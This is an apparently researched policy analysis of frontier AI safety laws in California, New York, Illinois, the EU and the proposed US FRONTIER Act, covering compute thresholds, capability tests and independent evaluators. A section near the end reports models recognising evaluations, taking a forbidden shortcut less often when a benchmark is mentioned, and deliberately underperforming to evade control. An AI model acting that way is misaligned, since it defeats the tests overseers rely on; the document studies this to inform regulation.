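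Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

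| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
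| Publish how the developer assesses capabilities | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report the results | Summaries, large developers | Summaries, large developers | Summaries, large developers |
| Run particular tests | No | No | No |
| Outside check | Developer discloses whether it used one | Developer discloses whether it used one | Yearly audit of compliance |

### How much testing the developer's framework requires

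None of the three laws states which tests a large developer must run, how hard it must try to bring out a model's abilities, or what score is dangerous. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them.

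Suppose two large developers train equally capable models. One promises in its framework to run a trial in which volunteers with basic scientific training attempt difficult laboratory tasks with and without the model. The other promises only to test its model with multiple-choice questions on biology. Both companies comply with SB 53 if they do what they promised and publish a summary. If the first runs out of time and uses the multiple-choice questions instead of its trial, it breaks the law, even though it has tested its model as much as the second has.

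A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise little. But researchers, customers and journalists can read and compare the frameworks, and each framework must explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards and accepted industry practice. A developer that sells in the EU already has to evaluate its systemic-risk models there, so it gains little from promising less in California.

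A developer can also change its framework, but in California it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company can therefore replace a poor test without waiting for a regulator, but it can also drop a demanding test after seeing an unwelcome result. The main protections against that are the published explanation and a ban on materially false statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

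The Illinois audit should make it harder for developers to break their commitments unnoticed, because an auditor can find that a developer skipped a test its framework required. But the audit does not cover whether the framework requires enough, so a developer that commits to little could pass every year.

Within these limits, a company's framework can treat evidence that a model is weak as a rebuttal. It might require a quick set of tests for every new model and exempt those scoring below a certain level from further testing and special safeguards. But the company writes, applies and can revise this rule, and its statutory duties stay in place whatever the result.

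### A harmless model above the threshold

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a language model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The training data is poor, and the model is worse at everything than models trained with a tenth of the compute. Independent testers confirm that it can't help with weapons or cyberattacks.

In the EU, the company could send these results to the Commission and ask it to lift the systemic-risk duties. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, it could have certified the model as exempt. Under SB 53, the model is still a frontier model. If the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, and its framework must cover the model. The company must also report critical incidents, although a weak model is unlikely to cause any.

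If the company abandons the model without releasing it, much of this never arises, because the transparency report is due only on release. But the company remains a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and has no provision for losing that status after a failure. The company must still publish a framework for frontier models, even if the abandoned model is its only one.

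A change in revenue can reduce the company's duties, but test results cannot. If its revenue fell to $400 million, it would leave the large-developer class the following year, even if its next model were extremely dangerous. Similarly, a company whose revenue rises from $100 million to $2 billion during 2027 does not become a large developer until 2028.

A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on regulating companies instead of models defends tests like this one. It argues that criteria based on a model's characteristics, such as compute, can go out of date quickly, and that regulators already supervise whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change fast. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a better guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff than to how much harm its model could do. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell, for example, may have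 more compute than an established business.

### Fixed trigger or rebuttable presumption

A fixed trigger is simple to administer because developers can work out their duties from their compute and revenue, and no official has to judge whether a model is dangerous. SB 1047's exemption would have required a new state office to receive certificates and, in practice, people who could spot bad ones. The EU's procedure requires experts who can compare a model with the leading models, and it sets no deadline for answering providers. Under SB 53, reports go to an existing emergency office, and developers make most of the technical judgements.

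A fixed trigger also keeps developers reporting on models that test as harmless. If developers could exempt those models, the public would see reports only on the worrying ones, and researchers need both to learn how well compute predicts danger. A model that seems harmless may also look more dangerous months later, after someone has built better tools for it. An exempt developer may have no reason to reassess the model, but one that remains covered has to keep its framework up to date.

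The argument for allowing rebuttal is that a trigger based on size imposes costs on people whose models pose no danger. How much this matters depends on what the duties cost. In the earlier example of 40 flagged models, test results would exempt 28.8 on average, including 0.9 dangerous ones. If all 40 developers applied for exemption and each application cost the developer and the regulator a combined $1 million, the total would be $40 million.

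| | Light duties | Heavy duties |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the duties per model | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Saved by exempting 28.8 models | $5.8 million | $288 million |
| Cost of 40 applications | $40 million | $40 million |
| Net saving | −$34.2 million | $248 million |
| Dangerous models exempted | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the duties are light, the exemption procedure costs more than it saves and also exempts a dangerous model. The savings cover the cost of the applications only if the duties cost at least about $1.4 million per model.

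With heavy duties, the $248 million saved by exemption comes to about $276 million for each dangerous model exempted. SB 1047 treated $500 million of damage as a critical harm. Exemption would cost more than it saved if the duties would have had a better than 55% chance of preventing one disaster of that size per dangerous model. For an attack that killed thousands of people, a much smaller chance would be enough. Rebuttal therefore makes most sense where duties are expensive and the worst likely harm is limited, or where the test is much better than 90% accurate at finding dangerous models.

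By this reasoning, the states' choices are fairly consistent. They attach a fixed trigger mainly to publishing and reporting, which is roughly what Heim and Koessler recommend for a measure as crude as compute. The final version of SB 1047 was harder to defend because it combined a fixed trigger with audits, a shutdown requirement and a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk. Only the ban depended on evidence about the model.

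The case for letting developers rebut the presumption may grow stronger over time, though less than critics tend to assume. If training compute keeps growing fourfold each year, frontier runs in three years will use 64 times as much compute as today's. Many more developers will be able to afford a run of today's size, so more models will exceed 10^26. But better methods will make a model trained with that much compute more capable than one from 2024, so the share of these models that is harmless may not grow. California could raise the threshold through its annual review of definitions, but this would exempt models below the new threshold whether they are strong or weak.

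Illinois has come closest to imposing duties that might justify letting developers rebut the presumption, since its yearly audit is a recurring cost. But exempting a single model would save most large developers little, because the audit and framework requirements apply to the company as a whole. A company that already has a dangerous model must meet both requirements, however many harmless models it trains.

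## What capability tests must show to confirm or rebut the presumption

Breaking into a practice network once shows that a model can do it, but testers learn much less from a failure, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, more time or clearer instructions. This matters most where test results can lift a developer's duties, as in the EU and under the exemption that California dropped, because the developer then has to use failed attempts as evidence that its model lacks the capability.

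### Why failures prove less than successes

Suppose testers give a model 20 attempts at a hacking exercise and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A hundred straight failures would lower that limit to about 3%, but even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can run thousands of attempts. Extra attempts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't show how the model would do with better tools.

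Testers therefore look for an upper bound, meaning tasks so hard that the model fails even with good support. Such tasks are difficult to write for the leading models. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish an upper bound with those tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

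A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 sometimes refused outside testers' questions, leaving the testers to either count the refusal as a failure or send the question to an older model. Anthropic reduces this problem by running many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of tasks. If a developer tests only the version it sells, the scores partly measure safeguards, which do not count towards a rebuttal in the EU.

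Successes can mislead as well. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that benchmark answers leak onto the web, where a model with a search tool can come across them, and that in some cases the model recognised the test and obtained its answers. A tester who reads the record of the attempt can spot this and throw out the result, but no comparable check can prove that a model that failed a test lacks the capability.

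The most useful evidence for a rebuttal shows why the model fails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report published with the model, concludes that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The reasons include weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Reviewers found the model kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. This is better evidence than a low score alone because it suggests better prompting would not have helped.

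### Benchmarks for the EU classification

A provider that disputes that its model has "high-impact capabilities" has to compare it with the most advanced models, but the Commission has no official benchmark for this. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, suggests one that would combine scores on six existing benchmarks covering general knowledge, difficult science questions, mathematics, programming and machine-learning work.

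To weight the benchmarks, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. They interpret that combination as general capability. Their illustration takes its weights from the results of more than 30 models on four of the benchmarks. To score a new model, a regulator would multiply each of its results, as a fraction between 0 and 1, by the benchmark's weight, add the four products and subtract 5.25. For an invented model, the products are:

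| Benchmark | Weight | Invented model's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.66 | 1.72 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.85 | 1.68 |

The products add up to 5.92, so the model scores about 0.67. A regulator would choose a reference model on the border of the class, and any model that scored at least as high would have high-impact capabilities. The illustration used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99.

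The hypothetical model therefore stays outside the class. If better prompting raised its GPQA-diamond result to 54%, its score would be about 1.06 and the model would be in the class.

To save money, a provider would start with the cheapest test and stop if the model did badly. In the illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. If the broad knowledge test in the earlier example were MMLU-Pro, the developer with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a forecast score of 64% would leave the class at this step. But a one-point margin would be a poor reason to release the developer, because a forecast can easily be wrong by much more than that.

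Hobbhahn and colleagues want to rank models, so testing them all in the same reasonable way is enough, even without the best possible elicitation. That is sensible for the EU's question of whether a model matches the leading ones. But it would be a mistake to use the same scores as evidence that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, because an attacker can use better tools than the standard test allows.

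They recommend revising the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. They would drop a benchmark from the basket once the three best models scored within one percentage point of the maximum. In 2025, they thought HumanEval might already be too easy to distinguish the leading models. The reference model becomes outdated just as quickly: GPT-4o came out in 2024, and a class that began at its level would now include many models far behind the best.

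Their proposal also addresses providers that test too lightly. If the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods a provider says it used, the regulator's results prevail. They add that a low score would embarrass a company in front of customers. That deterrent is weaker for providers whose models are already known to be mediocre, and such providers are the most likely to seek a rebuttal.

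The larger problem is that these benchmarks do not measure danger. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the established benchmarks were not designed for the systemic risks that EU rules target. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying systemic risk, and note that coding benchmarks would not help assess biological ability. Another of the centre's studies, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining a capability trigger with benchmarks for particular dangers, which it says are still in development.

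### Tests in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy

Tests of dangerous capabilities more directly assess whether a model could cause the harm that worries the regulator. How directly depends on the type of harm, because testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer but cannot let it make a pathogen.

In biology, testers mostly use knowledge questions and planning exercises. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer planning tasks, above the company's pass mark of 0.80. These results confirm that the model knows a great deal of virology, but not that a novice using it could carry out laboratory work, which takes practical skill and often goes wrong. Anthropic plans to drop another biology test because it doubts that a good score means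 the model's designs would work.

A few years ago, a developer could cite low scores on such tests as evidence that its model was harmless, but most leading models now pass the quick ones. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its safety policy, calls the result a "zone of ambiguity" because the company can no longer argue strongly that biological risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. The company treats its recent models as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and applies the matching safeguards, without claiming to have proved that the models can do this.

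That is close to a self-imposed rebuttable presumption, in which a company keeps the precautions in place while the results are ambiguous.

Cybersecurity tests provide firmer confirmation because a working attack on real software is itself the dangerous act, and the tester can check whether the attack worked. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded its predecessor across Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and the company described its overall cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any model it had released. A provider could hardly rebut the presumption for such a model by showing that it was weak at something else. A weaker model's failures on these tests have the limits as evidence already described, and they apply only to the software and tools in the test.

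Autonomy covers what a model can do on its own over a long period, including whether it could take over AI research. Testers can look for evidence of autonomy in results outside the test. Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress for a sustained period and whether the model could nearly replace its researchers. It answered no to both for Mythos 5.1. This evidence avoids the artificiality of short exercises, but only a company that uses the model heavily in its own research has it. A small developer whose staff seldom use the model could truthfully report no acceleration and learn nothing about the model's potential.

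On this question, METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, together with earlier trends. METR also ran a few tests of its own. Two months later, METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 (2026) found the new model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A careful evaluator can honestly reach that conclusion, but it would be hard to use in a rebuttal that has to be "manifestly" convincing.

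Some test results neither confirm nor rebut the presumption. On a test simulating a covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had nearly reached the top of the scale and the people they tried to influence were simulated.

### Studies with people

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do something, ideally by comparing a group with the model to a similar group without it. This is the most relevant evidence on misuse because it reflects both the model's knowledge and the user's ability to act on it. It also separates the model's contribution from what people could have found with a search engine.

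Such studies need many participants before a failure to find uplift is informative. Suppose 20 people attempt a laboratory task with a model and 20 without it, and six succeed in the first group and four in the second. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 17-point reduction to a 37-point increase. A developer could accurately report no statistically significant uplift, even though the results are compatible with a model that more than doubles the success rate.

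Laboratory trials are also slow. Anthropic supported an extensive one and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A finding of danger therefore probably still applies to later models, but a reassuring result goes out of date with the next release.

Expert ratings are quicker. For Mythos 5.1, specialists worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for insights like those of a world-leading expert. The disagreement among the chemists shows how much such ratings depend on who uses the model and what that person already knows.

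In a second exercise, teams of biologists and specialists in using language models worked on a defensive task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Teams with plant-disease experts scored slightly higher than teams with general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests uplift, but the evidence is only the participants' opinion because no team worked without the model.

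### Comparison with a model already assessed

A developer can avoid some of this work by showing that its new model is no more capable than one that has already passed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses this reasoning. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce weapons experts. It reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses behind the earlier conclusion.

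A comparison like this takes little effort and is fairly convincing if both models take the same tests with the same tools. It can hold even when elicitation is somewhat weak, as long as the tests underestimate both models about equally. But any mistake about the old model carries over to the new one. The earlier decision may also be narrow. For example, Anthropic decided only that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare experts in developing new weapons. The model might still help those experts, and the company continued to treat it as able to help with known weapons.

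Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can let capabilities creep upwards. If each model scores two points higher than the last, every increase looks modest, but after ten models the newest is 20 points above the only one that anyone tested thoroughly. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to compare every new model with the original reference model.

### Forecasts and unfinished models

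In the EU, a provider may have to argue against the presumption before the model exists. It can train several small models with the planned method, measure how their scores rise with compute, and extrapolate to the full-size model. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research in which three underlying factors explained 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and a measure built from those factors rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. But they describe predicting a model's capability from scaling laws as "still elusive".

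A forecast based on industry-wide averages could be far off. At 0.79 for each tenfold difference in compute, the 41-fold gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles is a gap in the logarithm of the odds of:

0.79 × log₁₀(41) ≈ 1.27

If a typical model would score 50%, models at those percentiles would score about 35% and 65%. A forecast from the developer's own small models should avoid some of that error, but it is still more reliable for a broad average than for one skill. The small models may all score zero on a difficult task, and a trend fitted to those scores can't show when larger models would begin to succeed.

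Recent forecasts of broad capability trends have been reasonably accurate. METR found its Mythos 5 results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 sped up the company's research about as much as earlier models would suggest. Both are loose checks made after training. They give some support to a forecast that next year's model will improve about as much as this year's did, but hardly any to a forecast that it will lack a particular dangerous skill.

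Developers can replace part of the forecast with measurement by testing checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model. Anthropic tests several during training and bases its final decision on the release version and the trend leading up to it. If a checkpoint shows a dangerous ability, the developer can add protections before training ends. A negative result shows only that the ability had not appeared by then, and reinforcement learning late in training can add a lot of skill. An early reassuring result should therefore support at most a provisional release from duties, followed by another test of the finished model.

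### How certain a regulator should be

Since no test can prove that a model is harmless, a regulator has to decide how much doubt to accept. The AI Act doesn't specify a percentage, but a regulator could choose a sensible one by comparing the consequences of wrongly confirming the presumption with those of wrongly rebutting it.

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous after it has passed its tests. Count the cost of regulating a harmless model as 1, and the cost of releasing a dangerous model from its duties as R. If the regulator lifts the duties, the expected cost is p × R. If it keeps them, the expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. Lifting them is better when:

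p × R < 1 − p, which gives p < 1 / (R + 1)

If exempting a dangerous model costs 50 times as much as needlessly regulating a safe one, the presumption should be rebutted only when the probability that the model is dangerous is below 1/51, or about 2.0%. If the duties cost $10 million per model, this ratio means that exempting a dangerous model costs $500 million on average, after allowing for the chance that the duties would not have prevented the harm.

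In the earlier example of 40 flagged models, 9 of them dangerous, the test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. On average, 0.9 dangerous models and 27.9 harmless ones pass, so the probability that a model with a pass is dangerous is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 27.9) ≈ 3.1%

The test has reduced the probability of danger considerably from 22.5%, but a pass is still not enough to lift the duties. At 95% sensitivity, only 0.45 dangerous models would pass on average, and a model that passed would have a 1.6% probability of being dangerous, which is low enough to lift the duties. Making the test better at clearing harmless models would lower the probability much less. Even if it cleared 99% of them, a pass at 90% sensitivity would leave a 2.8% probability of danger.

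| Cost of a miss, compared with needless regulation | Lift the duties only if the probability of danger is below | Sensitivity the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | 69% |
| 50 times | 2.0% | 94% |
| 500 times | 0.2% | 99.4% |

The table is based on the same 40 models and a test that clears 90% of harmless ones. It suggests that the standard of proof should depend on the danger. A fairly ordinary test could justify lifting duties meant to prevent fraud, but almost no existing test could justify lifting those meant to prevent a pandemic.

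The probability that a model is dangerous after it passes a test also depends on the probability before the test. If one in ten models slightly above the threshold is dangerous, a model that passes the original test has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough at a ratio of 50. If half the models far above the threshold are dangerous, a model that passes still has a 10% chance. This supports the Commission's practice of considering how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

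A developer could also offer a second test. If it was as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, passing both would reduce the probability from 3.1% to about 0.4%. The errors are likely to be related, however, because a dangerous model that passed the first test because it lacked good tools may pass the second for the same reason. In the example, the second test has to catch at least 44% of the dangerous models that the first one missed to bring the probability below 2.0%. If the first test was multiple choice, another multiple-choice exam is unlikely to catch that many, but a study with human participants might.

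Sensitivity is the hardest number to obtain. To measure a sensitivity of around 95% to within 2.5 percentage points, testers would need about 300 models that they already knew to be dangerous. No such collection exists, so a claim that sensitivity is 95% rather than 90% would rest mostly on expert judgement. Regulators can still use the rule to ask a developer how many dangerous models its tests would have missed, and why it thinks so.

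### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model performs as well as it can during testing. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts that assumption in doubt. The UK AI Security Institute's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

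A model can consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness affects a decision, using tools that interpret the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness affected a decision in 43% of test conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters for a rebuttal because low scores remain good evidence of weakness if a model tries harder in tests, but not if it holds back.

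The clearest measured effects concern models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but it is a serious warning for anyone testing whether a model will follow rules. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that the testing organisation Apollo Research gave strong awareness as a reason it could not properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

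Capability tests are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested, because the model would still have to underperform deliberately to score worse on virology, for example. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises research by the UK institute showing that models can sometimes underperform deliberately when told to. The researchers had no evidence then of models doing so spontaneously, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances either.

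Those findings are reassuring only if testers could have detected awareness. A main way to detect it is to read a model's written reasoning, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the institute's December report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

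More realistic tests help keep models from suspecting that they are being tested. In AISI's simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, models considered that possibility substantially less often than in an existing framework. Realism is harder to achieve in biology, where a request for help with a weapon looks like a test regardless of context.

Even rare underperformance would make the cost rule unreliable. Suppose the improved test detects 95% of dangerous models that perform as well as they can, but one of the nine dangerous models deliberately underperforms and always passes. On average, 0.4 of the other eight also pass. The probability that a passing model is dangerous is then 1.4 / (1.4 + 27.9), or about 4.8%, three times the earlier 1.6%. A second test of the same kind would not help, because the model would underperform on that one too. Training the model further on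 the task or examining its internal activity would be more likely to expose the underperformance.

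## Who runs the tests and what follows from them

Capability test results are rarely clear, so it matters who runs the tests and who interprets them. A developer knows its model best but benefits from a reassuring result. An outside evaluator has less at stake, unless it hopes to be rehired, but it may see only what the developer chooses to show. A public body can demand to see more, but only if it has the legal power and enough skilled staff.

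### Developers testing their own models

Under the American state laws, the developer chooses and pays for the tests, and no state official has to approve the model. A developer would break the law by releasing a model it had promised in its framework to hold back, but California's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a company large enough to need a framework.

Developers have an advantage in testing their own models because they can test unfinished and "helpful-only" versions and read records of how people use the model. Outsiders cannot easily get the same access, so proposals for outside evaluation mostly add a second opinion to the developer's own tests.

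### Independent evaluators

The developer usually pays the independent evaluator, and the two agree on the terms of the work. METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, relied mainly on scores and answers that Anthropic supplied. An evaluator that relies on the developer's material can find bad reasoning in the developer's report, but it will struggle to find a dangerous ability that the developer never tested for. It can warn the developer, and the public if its contract allows, but it can't stop a release.

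Two California bills from 2025 were meant to make such evaluators more trustworthy. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies, called independent verification organisations in later versions, to verify AI models. Developers would choose whether to apply to one, so the scheme did not depend on a compute threshold. In early versions, developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That would give them a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient verifier.

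AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would let anyone report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. The public would know who the auditors were, but enrolment would not show that they were able to test whether a model could help with weapons. Neither bill became law in 2025.

### Public testing bodies

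Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may do so when a provider's documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can request access to a model through its software interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers extend to models before release and that the Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request.

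A provider can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to test it. But if an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act protects confidential information and does not require the Commission to publish evaluation results.

The Office has to choose its cases carefully. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but they worked on research funding and industrial policy as well as safety. The Commission also invited bids that year for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety.

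In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic submits its models to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary federal framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the framework was complete, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

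In June, the government had already acted on a bad finding without any such framework. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that, days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models because the government had discovered a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department used export controls, and LawAI, a legal research group, notes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw public access altogether. LawAI took this as evidence that Congress urgently needed to pass a law.

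| | Developer tests | Independent evaluator tests | Public body tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer | Usually the developer | Mostly taxpayers |
| What access? | Complete | Whatever the contract or law provides | By agreement in the US, by legal power in the EU |
| Who sees the results? | The developer, with a summary for the public | The developer, and sometimes regulators and the public | The government and usually the developer |
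| Can a bad result stop a release? | Only if the developer decides to stop | Not directly | Yes in the EU, but CAISI has no such power of its own |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sorts their developers by revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

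| Developer | Financial test | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | None |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment of whether its safety measures are adequate |

Suppose the company in the earlier example, with $2 billion in annual revenue and a weak model above 10^26 operations, had earned that much for three years, for a total of $6 billion. If it had also spent $10 billion on AI, it would need both checks however harmless its model was. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would need neither, even if its model was the most dangerous of all. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's supporters argue that linking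 coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators. The spending test alone would do that, and the revenue test only adds an exemption for laboratories that spend heavily but earn little.

The continuing assessment is the bill's main innovation. A very large developer must hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. To get a licence, the verifier must submit its proposed benchmarks and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The developer must give the verifier unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. The verifier reports at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress a bad report. The public gets a redacted copy.

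The verifier has to decide whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This question is broader than what the model can do, because a very useful model could be acceptable at a level of danger that would rule out a less useful one. Answering it also requires the kind of risk estimate that Koessler and colleagues considered too unreliable to base such decisions on.

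If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill sets a penalty for failing to respond, but none specifically for responding and rejecting the advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so how strongly the bill binds developers to fix weaknesses would depend on those rules.

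The verifier must refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

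The EU procedure puts the burden of proof on the provider, but it decides only whether the company has to test its model and manage the risks. An American order could stop the company from using the model at all. It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before stopping a model than before requiring tests.

The Act would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, including independent verification. A law like AB 1405 might survive in part because its duties fall on auditors. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought only a rival bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing, had a chance before 2027.

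### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) covers developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. The developer must also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so a laboratory with no products would be covered if it spent enough on research.

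Each covered developer would test its own models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and automated AI research. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, answers to reasonable questions and access to the most capable models. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The developer could generally restrict only the disclosure of confidential information.

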